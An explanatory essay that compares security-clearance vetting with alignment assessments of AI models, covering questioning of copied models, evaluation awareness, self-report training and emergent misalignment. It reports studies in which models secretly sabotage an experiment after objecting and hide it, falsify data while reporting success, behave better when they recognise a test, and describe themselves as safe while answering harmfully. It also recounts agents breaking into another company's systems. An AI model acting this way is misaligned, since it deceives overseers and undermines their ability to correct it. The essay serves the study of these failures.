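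DCSA's April 2026 guidance, *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria*, ended periodic reinvestigations for contractors' employees, but they must complete a vetting questionnaire every five years, more often than before, whatever their clearance level. The self-report helps the agency search the records. According to the guidance, the government wants current information directly from the person because it makes the automated checks more effective and saves investigators time finding people.

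By the end of June 2026, DCSA had almost entirely stopped offering periodic reinvestigations. According to the Performance Accountability Council, continuous vetting then covered about 78% of the people enrolled or due to be enrolled. Coverage was 54% in "public trust" jobs, which carry responsibility but don't involve national security. The council aims to cover everyone by September 2028.

The council nevertheless rated its progress on managing risk as "poor", because improvements to continuous vetting were late. DCSA's backlog of background investigations also grew from about 101,000 to 121,000 in one quarter, partly because investigators had to follow up alerts. The council did not report the number of alerts or how many uncovered a real problem, so its figures show how many people the checks cover but not how well the checks work.

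Most alerts will have nothing to do with spying. Taylor and Snow (2010) estimate that fewer than 10 in a million people with access to secrets ever commit treason. Suppose a million cleared people include 10 spies, and that a third of the spies and 5% of everyone else have money trouble on record. The checks would flag about 3 spies and 50,000 loyal people. An agency may still want to know about serious debts so it can help people before they become desperate, but it can't treat debt as a sign of espionage.

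Checks of bank records also miss spies who aren't paid. Of the 172 people in Herbig's study who are known to have been paid or not, 94 received nothing. Agents stopped about half of these 94 before they passed any information, and about a quarter acted out of loyalty to another country or cause and did not ask for money. Only 44 of the 209 reportedly showed unexplained wealth while spying. Of the four people described above, Ames is the one automated checks would most likely have exposed. Montes left almost nothing for them to find, and Teixeira's activity was on a work computer and in a private chat group.

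The five-year questionnaire can reveal things that the records miss, such as foreign friends, but only if people answer honestly. Benjamin Bishop, a defense contractor in Hawaii with a Top Secret clearance, had an affair with a Chinese graduate student and gave her classified information. When he declared his foreign contacts, as required, he listed her under a masculine version of her name.

Many spying careers are also much shorter than five years. In Herbig's study, 92 of the 209 were stopped before they passed anything or within a year of starting. Someone who spies for one year has a one in five chance of having to fill in the questionnaire that year. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst who gave a huge number of documents to WikiLeaks, was arrested about six months after she began.

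The old reinvestigations had an advantage over automated checks because investigators talked to people. *Be Aware*, an article on how spies are caught, says that friends and colleagues often notice odd hours, sudden spending or signs of stress, and that this sometimes came out in a reinvestigation. A direct question may also get an answer that nobody would have volunteered. In a 1994 poll that Herbig cites, only about half of people said they would immediately report a coworker who broke security rules. The rest said they would first try to persuade the coworker to stop, and actual reporting was extremely rare.

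The government may not lose much by ending reinvestigations, since Ames and Montes both passed theirs. But it will depend more on coworkers to volunteer concerns. In focus groups, people said they would more readily report behavior obviously connected to security, such as taking classified papers home, than drinking or marital trouble. That suggests agencies should ask their staff to report a short list of specific acts.

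### What rare betrayal says about vetting

Defenders of the clearance system can object that a few notorious cases prove very little. If a million people hold clearances and 10 of them betray their country, the system is right about 99.999% of the people it trusts. Almost any method would make some mistakes with that many people, and journalists write about the spies rather than the loyal majority.

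The objection is right that a handful of spies can't show that vetting is inaccurate. But, as with polygraph screening, the high success rate doesn't show that it is accurate either, because clearing everyone might do almost as well. Suppose an agency finds 10 spies among its staff. Vetting might have turned away 90 others, stopping 90% of would-be spies, or it might have turned away none. Telling these cases apart would require knowing what the rejected applicants would have done with access, which nobody can observe.

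The individual cases are better evidence about what an agency did with the information it had, but hindsight makes some warnings look stronger than they were. The colleague who suspected Montes had little evidence, and security officers presumably hear similar suspicions about loyal analysts. Acting on all of them would have harmed many innocent people.

The warning about Ames was different because it concerned a fact the CIA could check, namely whether his wife's family had given him the money for the house.

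## Questioning an AI model that can be copied and reset

People who question AI models can ask exact copies of a model the same question under different conditions, and no copy has access to the others' answers. This comes close to putting the same person in two situations and comparing the results. A security agency can't do that, so it can't observe what a rejected applicant would have done with access to secrets.

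The AI models here are large language models, programs such as GPT and Claude that write text and, as "agents", can also run software and carry out long tasks. Developers and outside evaluators use alignment assessments to find out whether a model has the goals and values its developer intended and acts on them. Asking the model is one of the easiest methods, but the reasons for trusting a person's answers may not apply to a model.

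### Snapshots, copies and resets

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A snapshot is one fixed version of those weights. Anyone who has a snapshot can load it onto many computers and run thousands of identical copies of the model at once.

Each copy starts a session with the same weights and whatever text the operator and user give it. It writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time, usually choosing each at random according to probabilities it has calculated, so identical copies can answer the same question differently. The weights don't change during a session, so the next session starts with no record of the first unless someone saves the text and shows it to the model again.

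A person who fails a memory test for malingering can read about the test before taking another. A model that is reset after each session can't prepare this way, so a questioner can try 100 approaches and learn from each failure, while the model encounters each approach for the first time. But developers may train later versions of the model on published descriptions of the tests.

A drawback of resetting is that a fresh copy doesn't remember what other copies did last week, so if someone asks whether it deleted any files, it can only guess or read a log. Past acts are the easiest thing to check in people, but a model can report its own from memory only within a single session.

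### What repetition can show

If a model gives a certain answer with probability p, the chance that the answer appears at least once in n independent samples is:

P(at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model gives an answer 1% of the time, that answer has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 independent samples. The samples are independent if each copy chooses its words at random and can't see the other answers. Repeating the question is nearly useless if the operator has set the model to always choose the most probable word.

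If an answer never appears in 300 samples, it is probably rarer than 1%, but it may still matter. An answer with a probability of 0.01% has only a 3% chance of appearing in 300 samples, yet a service that handles a million conversations a day would produce it about 100 times a day.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran the same fictional scenario 20 times with each of 12 models to measure how often models secretly sabotage work they have objected to. In the scenario, an AI agent is helping a research team with an experiment that would weaken a model's ability to describe itself. The agent has objected, and the team has decided to go ahead. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an action once, and the other ten models never did.

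Twenty runs can show that a behavior recurs, but they give only a rough estimate of how often. Gemini's true rate of hidden sabotage in this scenario could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 74%. A model that secretly sabotaged the experiment 5% of the time would have a 36% chance of never doing so in 20 runs.

Asking the same question many times also produces false admissions. If a model with no secret goal wrongly admits to one in 1% of its answers, 300 samples will probably include at least one such admission, so a single admission among 300 is weak evidence. The questioner has to compare the model's admission rate with the rate among models known to have no secret goal. If the rate is 1% for those models and 3% for models that do have a secret goal, 3,000 samples from each kind would give about 30 admissions against 90, which is a clear difference.

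The other advantage is that an evaluator can tell copies of the same model different purposes for the questions and keep everything else the same. Researchers studying whether the purpose affected prisoners' answers had to compare different prisoners. If 100 of 1,000 copies admit something when told one purpose and 140 of 1,000 do when told another, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The comparison shows that the stated purpose affects the answers, but not which answers are true.

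An evaluator can also save a session and restart it from the same point. In one session that Lynch and colleagues describe, Gemini replaced an experiment's data with zeros and then reported that the run had completed successfully. It admitted the change after the fictional project leader asked whether the run had used the approved data and whether the summary had left out any local changes. Unlike a detective questioning a suspect, evaluators could return to the moment before those questions and put each question to a different set of copies to find out which one produced the admission.

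### A hundred copies are not a hundred witnesses

Agreement among copies of a model is weaker evidence than agreement among people who don't know each other. When 100 such people give the same account, their agreement is strong evidence because they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake, but copies of a model may all have learned the same false answer in training.

The effect is easy to calculate for an average of several answers. Suppose each answer has an error with variance σ², and any two errors correlate r. The variance of the average error is then σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n, whereas n independent answers would have an average error with variance σ² / n. The effective number of independent answers is therefore:

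effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 answers and a correlation (r) of .5, the effective number is 100 / 50.5, or about two. A million more copies would not raise it above two, because the limit is 1/r. If r is .9, even an unlimited number of copies counts as about 1.1 witnesses.

Here r stands for the error that copies share about the fact in question, and it can be high even if their answers use different words. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, point out that a model asked a general question about itself tends to repeat stock claims it learned in training about being helpful and harmless. If those claims are false for one copy, they are false for all of them. To measure r, the questioner would need to already know many facts about models, and r may differ between kinds of questions.

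Sampling a snapshot ten thousand times can show very precisely how often it denies having a secret goal, but not whether the denial is true. In the first section's example, one denial lowered the probability that an applicant was hiding something from 5% to 3.1%. Ten independent denials of the same strength would lower it to about 0.04%, but ten denials from copies that would all give the same answer would leave it at 3.1%.

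Asking models from other companies to examine the same transcript should help, but many models are trained on similar text and may make the same mistakes. A different kind of evidence, such as a log, is more useful for the same reason that a background investigation is a better second step than another polygraph test.

### Penalties and promises

Applicants for a security clearance risk losing their jobs and possibly going to prison if they lie, but an AI copy whose session is about to end has no career to lose and won't remember any punishment.

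The earlier formula for clearance applicants shows how bad this could be. Suppose a model acts to preserve a goal that its developer would remove if they learned of it. Honesty then gives the model no chance of a good outcome, and if the model is also indifferent to punishment, it does better by lying unless it is certain to be caught.

This assumes that the model acts to protect its goals. If it doesn't, it has no such reason to lie, but penalties don't make it honest either. Its answers depend mainly on what training has taught it to say.

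Even if the model keeps no memory, the developer can still keep a log. A proven lie then damages the credibility of every copy of the same snapshot, which gives the snapshot a kind of reputation. This reputation helps the questioner decide how much to trust the next answer, but it deters lying only if the model gives weight to what happens to other copies or later versions.

Developers could also reduce the penalties for honesty, as aviation regulators have tried to do for pilots. A developer could promise to preserve the weights of a model that admits an unwanted goal, or to take its objections seriously. In the sabotage scenario, the fictional project leader instead restricted the agent's right to post after it objected twice. In the run described above, Gemini then wrote in its reasoning that cancelling the job would alert the team, so it should "intervene subtly". One fictional case is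 weak evidence, but it resembles the pilots' problem, where penalizing openness encourages people to hide things.

Such a promise works only if the model treats it as credible. The model can't consult a lawyer or wait to see whether the developer keeps the promise, and a scenario with an invented company and colleagues could just as easily include an invented promise. A developer could build a public record of kept promises, which later models might learn about from their training texts.

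Rewards could also produce false admissions, just as they can produce false injury claims. Evaluators could check for this by offering the same reward to copies they know have nothing to admit.

### Models that recognize a test

The bogus pipeline experiments found that people admit more when they believe a machine will expose their lies. A model trained on much of the internet has probably learned about such tricks and about tests of AI models, so it may recognize a bluff that would fool most students.

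Evaluators who warn a model that they will inspect it for lies are only partly bluffing. They can inspect its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, but no method reads these well enough to catch every lie. To test whether the warning makes a model more candid, they could plant a known fact in its training, warn half of the copies and compare how often each half admits to knowing it.

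A model that recognizes a test may also behave better than usual. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses that recognizing a test, saying so and acting on it are different things. It cites Needham and colleagues, who found that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from those of real use much better than chance. When other researchers changed the activations associated with this recognition, the models' behavior changed too, including whether they complied with harmful requests.

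Evaluators usually measure this awareness by having a second model search the first one's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". Such remarks can be rare. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports on 3,000 answers from each of six models to questions from the honesty benchmark MASK. Depending on the model, between 93.9% and 99.8% of the answers contained no sign of awareness. In at most 0.2%, the model explicitly recognized that it was being tested or changed its strategy because of this.

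Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) write in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that developers' published reports on recent models describe fewer remarks about being tested than before. It's impossible to tell from the reports whether the models recognize tests less often or just mention it less often, so low figures don't show that the models took the questions for real use. Asking "Do you think this is a test?" doesn't solve the problem, because the question changes the text the model is responding to and may suggest the idea.

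In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs. No model outside the Gemini family did so in more than two runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a test and in 4 of the other 8. There are too few runs to tell whether its suspicion affected its behavior, and it may also have suspected a test in some of the runs where it didn't mention one.

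The best way to address this problem is to look for awareness inside the model instead of in what it writes. To check such methods, researchers need conversations in which they know whether the model recognized a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create them by training a model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a special marker in its final answer whenever it recognized a test, without mentioning the marker or the test in its reasoning. The marker's frequency changed a lot when the instructions made the situation sound more or less like a test, which suggests that it largely tracks recognition. But a method that works on a model trained to keep silent about tests might still miss silence that arises in ordinary training, much as assessments that catch volunteers told to feign illness do worse with real claimants.

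A model's ability to recognize tests does more damage to an evaluation when the same feature reveals all of them. Suppose a badly behaved model has a 90% chance of recognizing any given test, and passes only the tests it recognizes. If recognition is independent from one test to the next, the model has only a 0.5% chance of passing 50 tests in a row. If the tests all share one telltale feature, which the model notices either in all of them or in none, it has a 90% chance of passing all 50. Evaluators therefore gain more from varying their tests than from repeating one test many times.

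### Comparison groups for models

An evaluator who gets a strange answer from a new model needs to know how other models respond, just as the MMPI's validity scales depend on how other people answer.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) offers a possible comparison group. Petrova and Burden put 24 models from nine companies through the same 904 scenarios, in which behaving well had some drawback, such as having to admit an embarrassing error. They tested behavior because a model can say that lying is wrong and still lie when the truth would put it at a disadvantage. Another model graded the responses from 1 to 5, and its scores correlated at .84 with human raters' scores on a sample of 50 scenarios. The models' averages ranged from 2.92 to 4.66, and 216 of the 276 pairs of models differed significantly.

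Models that did well on one kind of behavior tended to do well on others, except for self-preservation. If this pattern holds, an unusually bad result in one area is a reason to look harder at the rest. But the study compared 37 behaviors across only 24 models, several from the same company, so a few companies' training methods could explain much of the pattern.

These norms can show that a model is unusual, but not that it is honest. If all 24 models concealed the same thing, concealing it would look normal. Psychologists have groups of patients whose illness is documented, but nobody has a group of advanced models whose goals are known to be good.

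Evaluators can train a secret habit into some copies of a model, leave others alone, and compare the answers, whereas psychologists can only ask volunteers to pretend. Researchers call the altered copies model organisms. Because the researchers created the secret themselves, they have an unusually reliable criterion for judging the answers. However, an implanted habit may be easier to detect than one that developed by accident.

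### Logs in place of a life history

Investigators can compare a job applicant's answers with years of school, work and police records, and talk to people who have known the applicant. A new model snapshot may be only days old, and it may accept an invented past. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini read in its instructions that it had worked on the project for two months, and it learned the rest of its supposed history from messages the researchers had written.

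A developer can keep a more complete record of a model than any agency has of a person, including the training data, every earlier snapshot and a log of each action. But logs are independent evidence only if the model can't alter them, and they cover only the situations the model has been in.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators from METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, relied on logs to study what happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), drew on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers.

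The investigators could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. The evidence did include the agents' own accounts, in the form of reasoning and messages recorded at the time, which resemble a suspect's diary and letters more than an interview. An advantage of these records is that the agents didn't write them in answer to an investigator's questions. However, Lynch and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully show why it acted.

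There was too much material for people to read, so METR had copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, analyze most of it. About 5% of the agents under investigation were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but could not rule them out, so even its review of the record depended partly on trusting a model that was involved.

The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a proposal by METR for fuller investigations that would examine whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs caused its behavior. Investigators can't answer the first question from logs alone. They could run the same snapshot of the model in many altered versions of the incident, but only if the developer keeps the snapshot and gives them access.

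### Training a model to admit what it knows

Even a model with no reason to lie may be unable to describe its own behavior. Kutsyk and Zieliński cite research by Betley and colleagues, who trained models on examples of a habit without including any description of it, and found that some models could then describe the habit. According to later work by Wang and colleagues, this ability is severely limited when the habit appears only after a narrow trigger, such as a rare word. A false denial may therefore come from deception or from this inability. Researchers have tried to fix each problem separately.

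Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, worked on willingness. Their method, self-report fine-tuning, gives a model some extra training in admitting mistakes. They applied it to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as follows:

1. They prepared 385 factual questions at high-school level, each with a right and a wrong answer.
2. They trained the model on 770 short exchanges. In half of them it gives the right answer and confirms it when asked, and in the other half it gives the wrong answer and admits that it was false.
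3. They gave the trained model long tasks with a secret second goal and told it to keep that goal confidential. In one task it had to book flights only on American Airlines, even though they cost far more. In control runs it had no secret goal.
4. They then asked whether it had a hidden objective, repeating each question ten times per transcript.

Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 denied having a secret goal every time. With the training, it nearly always admitted one when it had one, and wrongly admitted one in at most 1% of cases when it didn't. The study summarizes this as an F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value:

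F1 = 2 × sensitivity × positive predictive value / (sensitivity + positive predictive value)

The score was 0 before the training and 0.98 after. Given equal numbers of runs with and without a secret goal, a score of 0.98 implies a sensitivity of about 96% to 97%.

Using follow-up questions, Li and colleagues recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of the secret goal, depending on the task, compared with none from the untrained model. In a harder version, they gave the model an innocent cover story to use if it let something slip, and the share of details recovered was unchanged in three of the four tasks. They counted a detail as recovered if it appeared in at least half of the ten repetitions. This rule removes random inventions but wouldn't remove a lie that every copy told.

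The model admitted more when the first question was multiple choice and later ones were more open. Asking whether it had done harm worked less well than asking directly about a hidden objective, partly because some of the hidden objectives weren't obviously harmful. Li and colleagues also suspect that earlier training makes models avoid calling themselves harmful.

Surprisingly, training the model to admit wrong answers to school questions also led it to admit secret goals in tasks of up to 150 turns. But those goals were in its written instructions, so it only had to reveal text it had been given. The results don't show that it could report a goal it had acquired through training, which is the more worrying case. The model also still completed its secret goals about as often as it did before the training.

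Base rates also limit the method. In the experiment, half the runs had a secret goal. If only one in 1,000 deployed agents had one, and the trained model made false admissions 1% of the time, only about 9% of its admissions would be real. The experiment was too small to show whether the rate of false admissions is 1% or far lower, and when secret goals are that rare, the difference would greatly change the share of admissions that are real.

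### Helping a model describe what it learned

Kutsyk and Zieliński studied habits that models acquire in training, using eight versions of the model Qwen3-14B. Seven had a hidden habit, such as replying in French after a certain code word or adding a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes, and the eighth was a control with none. For each version, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the original weights unchanged.

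To train the adapter, they first ran the model on examples from its own training data and on ordinary prompts, and compared its activations:

behavior direction = average activation on training examples − average activation on ordinary prompts

They then trained the adapter to push the model's activations in that direction while the model answered general questions about itself. The method also includes a correction that makes the model describe the habit in ordinary English. Without this correction, the model might, for example, start replying in French instead of reporting that it replies in French.

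The resulting reports revealed all seven habits. An earlier method trains one adapter on many altered models and then applies it to new ones. On the same set, its results ranged from near-perfect success to complete failure. Where it failed, it described the wrong habit more than 95% of the time. The new method roughly halved the rate of false reports.

The training questions were leading because they began the model's answer for it with words such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual", which presuppose that it has something to report. In a police interview, this could easily produce a false confession. To check for this problem, the researchers replaced the behavior direction with a random one. The model then failed to report the habit, so the leading words alone were not enough to produce the correct reports.

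It is debatable whether these are self-reports. The adapter strengthens a signal that the researchers extracted from the model's activations, so the answer is partly a measurement. That may make it more trustworthy than an ordinary answer, since it depends less on what the model would say unprompted. But the method requires the training data, which an auditor could also read, so the reports are most useful when they show something the auditor would miss by reading it. Kutsyk and Zieliński found that the reports sometimes predicted broad misconduct that wasn't obvious from the data.

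The two methods also affect the examined model differently. An auditor can remove the adapter and still have the original snapshot, but self-report fine-tuning changes the weights, so the model that makes the admissions is not quite the one the evaluators started with.

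## Whether an alignment assessment still holds after retraining

An alignment assessment examines one snapshot of a model, but developers usually keep training the model to correct faults and add skills, and customers fine-tune released models for their own work. This retraining changes the weights, so someone has to decide whether the old result applies to the new snapshot. Security agencies have a similar problem with cleared staff who change after they are hired.

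### What the result is about

Testing directly shows only how one snapshot of a model behaves. A developer may also want to claim that a whole line of models behaves well, or that its training process reliably produces well-behaved models. Both claims generalize from snapshots the developer has tested to ones it hasn't.

One product name can cover several snapshots. Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic used internally before offering it to a few customers, sometimes took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks and in rare cases seemed to cover this up. Anthropic then added training that penalized such behavior. According to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), all the severe incidents it observed involved earlier versions. An assessment of an early version would therefore have made the final one look worse than it was. Retraining can also make a model's behavior worse,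 so that an earlier assessment is too favorable.

The argument for applying an earlier assessment to a retrained model is that earlier models behaved well, the training method stayed the same, and the change was small. Each of these premises can be false or support the conclusion less than it seems to.

### Earlier models that behaved well

Anthropic thinks its earlier models were too bad at keeping secrets to hide consistent harmful goals during heavy use. It saw no warning signs of such goals, so it concludes that its way of building models tends not to produce them. It gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview than for earlier models because the jump in ability from its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, was unusually large.

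The argument gets weaker as models get better at hiding things. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When writing out long reasoning, earlier models succeeded about 0% of the time, compared with about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. That is still low, but a model that could do this reliably might have a clean record, just as an undetected spy would.

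A clean record also covers only a few models. If a training process produced a badly behaved model 26% of the time, independently each time, it would still produce ten good models in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰), so ten good models are only weak evidence against a failure rate of one in four.

Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky Mythos Preview was when it first deployed the model internally. The most worrying behavior came to light during real work inside the company, not in its tests.

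### The same training method

A developer that reuses a method also repeats its mistakes. In about 8% of the trial-and-error training episodes for Mythos Preview, a technical error gave the scoring code access to the model's private reasoning. This could teach a model to write reasoning that earns a high score, and Anthropic doesn't know how much effect it had. The same error had affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

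A method may also work differently on a more capable model. Anthropic deliberately tried to produce misaligned models, meaning models that act against the intended goals and values, and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce consistent or subtle misalignment. But those experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 models, and Anthropic says this significantly limits its confidence that the finding applies to Mythos Preview.

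### Small changes with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. An assessment before the fine-tuning would not have revealed it, and tests limited to coding afterwards would have missed most of the change.

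Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code with requests that gave a legitimate reason for it, such as teaching a security course. Those models did not become broadly misaligned on the ordinary test questions, so the code alone doesn't explain the effect. One explanation is that a model learns many characters, or personas, from its original training text. Giving users insecure code without warning fits a malicious persona, so training a model to do this would strengthen that persona in all contexts.

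*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that fine-tuning on four unrelated kinds of harmful data drew on the same pattern of activations, which was already present before fine-tuning. Removing this pattern from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%. Adding it to a model that had no harmful training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. If the harmful persona is already in the model, a small amount of training can bring it out.

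The original snapshot may therefore contain clues about what retraining will do. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations on test questions before narrow fine-tuning. These activations helped predict how well aligned the models' answers would be afterwards. An assessment could use such measurements to estimate how easily a model might become misaligned.

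Emergent misalignment is far from inevitable, however. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in OpenAI's GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models. It appeared late in training, after the model had nearly mastered the narrow task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping earlier. With medical data, stopping early prevented models from becoming generally untruthful in 67% of cases. This is good evidence that careful training reduces the risk, but the larger models were more susceptible, and developers have to keep testing during training to know when to stop.

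Harmless training data can also weaken a model's safeguards. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on ordinary instructions made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. A company that trains a model on customer-service conversations may therefore change how the model responds to requests for a phishing email.

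### Models trained to misbehave and then corrected

If a model could notice and report such changes, reassessing it would take much less work. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether a model's self-reports change when it becomes misaligned, and again when further training realigns it.

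They used the full, mini and nano sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned one copy of each on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, and another on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure code. They then tried to realign each copy by training it on the same questions with right answers, or on coding tasks with secure code. Counting the three originals, this gave them 15 versions to compare.

They measured each version in three ways:

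- For harmfulness, they gave it 320 prompts meant to provoke insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice. They collected ten answers to each prompt and kept only the most harmful, as judged by GPT-4.1.
- For intentions, they described situations and asked it to choose between a harmful and a harmless course of action.
- For self-assessment, they asked whether it was harmful or harmless. It answered by choosing a word, giving a number, rating its agreement with a statement, or replying to an unrelated question in a language that stood for one of the two traits.

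All scores run from 0 to 1, where higher means more harmful. The original models averaged 0.07 on harmfulness and 0 on harmful intentions. Their self-ratings averaged 0.04 across six traits, including honesty and helpfulness. The table shows the averages after each round of training.

| Version | Harmfulness | Harmful intentions | Self-rated harmfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
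| Then trained on right answers | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Trained on insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Then trained on secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The models rated themselves as more harmful when they became harmful and less harmful after the corrective training, although no training example had described them as harmful or harmless. Across the 15 versions, these self-ratings correlated at .79 with measured harmfulness.

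The correlation of .79 doesn't show that self-ratings can distinguish a mildly harmful model from a very harmful one at the same stage (original, misaligned or realigned). If self-ratings showed only a model's stage, and harmfulness never overlapped between stages, the rank correlation would already be .93.

A developer who relied on the trivia models' self-ratings would have thought realignment worked much better than it did. Self-rated harmfulness fell by 77%, but measured harmfulness fell by only 39%. The gap was mainly in the smaller models. The full model's measured harmfulness dropped from 0.80 to 0.18, which implies that mini and nano together averaged about 0.55 after realignment, down from 0.67. In the coding experiment, nano's harmfulness rose slightly after realignment, from 0.21 to 0.23.

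Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned without examining their own behavior. A model that has taken on a villain's persona can call itself harmful because a villain would. The researchers argue that the close match between self-ratings and behavior, including after realignment, suggests that the models represent their own behavior consistently. But a return to an ordinary helpful persona would also explain why the self-ratings fell. It could even explain the smaller models' results, if the persona's self-description recovered before its behavior did.

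The models also had no particular reason to hide anything. A model with a harmful goal might protect it by falsely reporting that the correction had worked.

### Harmful models that identify as safe

One of the same researchers, working with a different team, soon found models whose self-reports were badly wrong. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. They then described a safe AI system and a harmful one, and asked each trained model which it resembled more. The table compares these self-reports with the share of 350 test questions for which at least one of the model's ten answers was harmful.

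| Training data | Chose the harmful description | Gave a harmful answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risky financial, bad medical or extreme sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The question would have caught only three of the six harmful models. When the insecure-code model had to pick which of two answers it was more likely to give, it correctly picked its own answer 97% of the time if that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time if it was very harmful. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar but weaker split.

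The three models that called themselves safe still rated their misalignment at 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 before the fine-tuning. An evaluator who looked only for scores above 0.5 would have passed all three, but one who also asked the original model the same questions would have noticed the change.

It isn't clear why legal advice and medical advice had such different effects. A preliminary analysis found that, within each model, the activations associated with harmful conduct were almost unrelated to those associated with self-assessment. If that result holds, retraining can change a model's conduct without much changing its self-assessment.

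### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

Testing a retrained model's behavior is more reliable than asking the model about it, but ordinary tests can miss a fault that appears only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. On standard questions it almost never gave a misaligned answer. When they told it to answer in a template that looked like code, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned, though the questions had nothing to do with programming.

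The cue can also be a topic. Another version was trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers when a user said he was bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7% of the time when he said he was bored on a fishing trip.

Retraining a misaligned model on good behavior can leave some misalignment behind. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of good behavior. The second round of training nearly eliminated misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 0.41% of answers in the code template were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without the template.

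The other method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes bad behavior seem expected or permitted, to keep the model from adopting that behavior as part of its normal character. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". After training, the model almost never said it was Hitler without that instruction. With the instruction, it did so nearly every time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. Some versions also said they were Hitler when told never to adopt an unexpected character. A different inoculation instruction worked much better, so the result depends heavily on the wording.

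These faults are hard to find by asking more questions of the usual kind. If one test question in 1,000 resembles the retraining data, and the model misbehaves on 22% of those questions and no others, an evaluator who asks 800 questions has only about a 16% chance of seeing any misbehavior. Questioning more copies of the model in the same way is inefficient because they all share the same narrow fault. Outside evaluators who can see the retraining data can write questions that imitate its format and topics, which is a good reason to give them access.

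Anthropic accepts that its alignment audits provide less evidence about misalignment confined to narrow contexts than about goals a model pursues everywhere. For narrow misalignment, it relies more on monitoring and on watching the model in internal use. It also expects narrow misalignment to do less damage, because the model may never have an opportunity to cause serious harm in those contexts.

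### Training that changes the answers

Retraining can also change what a model says about itself while its conduct stays much the same. Developers use post-training to turn a program that continues text into a helpful assistant, and in doing so they shape how it talks about itself. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) compared models' questionnaire answers before and after post-training. In 62 of 67 pairs of models, the answers moved toward describing an inner life of warmth and meaning. Post-training also suppressed models' claims to have "unsafe" experiences themselves, though they could still readily attribute such experiences to others.

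*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) found a similar change by a different method. Before post-training, a model assigned slightly higher probability to statements such as "I feel anxious today" than to "You feel anxious today". After the first stage of post-training, it assigned higher probability to the "you" statements. The paper argues that anyone who wants to use such self-reports as evidence now has to show that the reported state caused the report.

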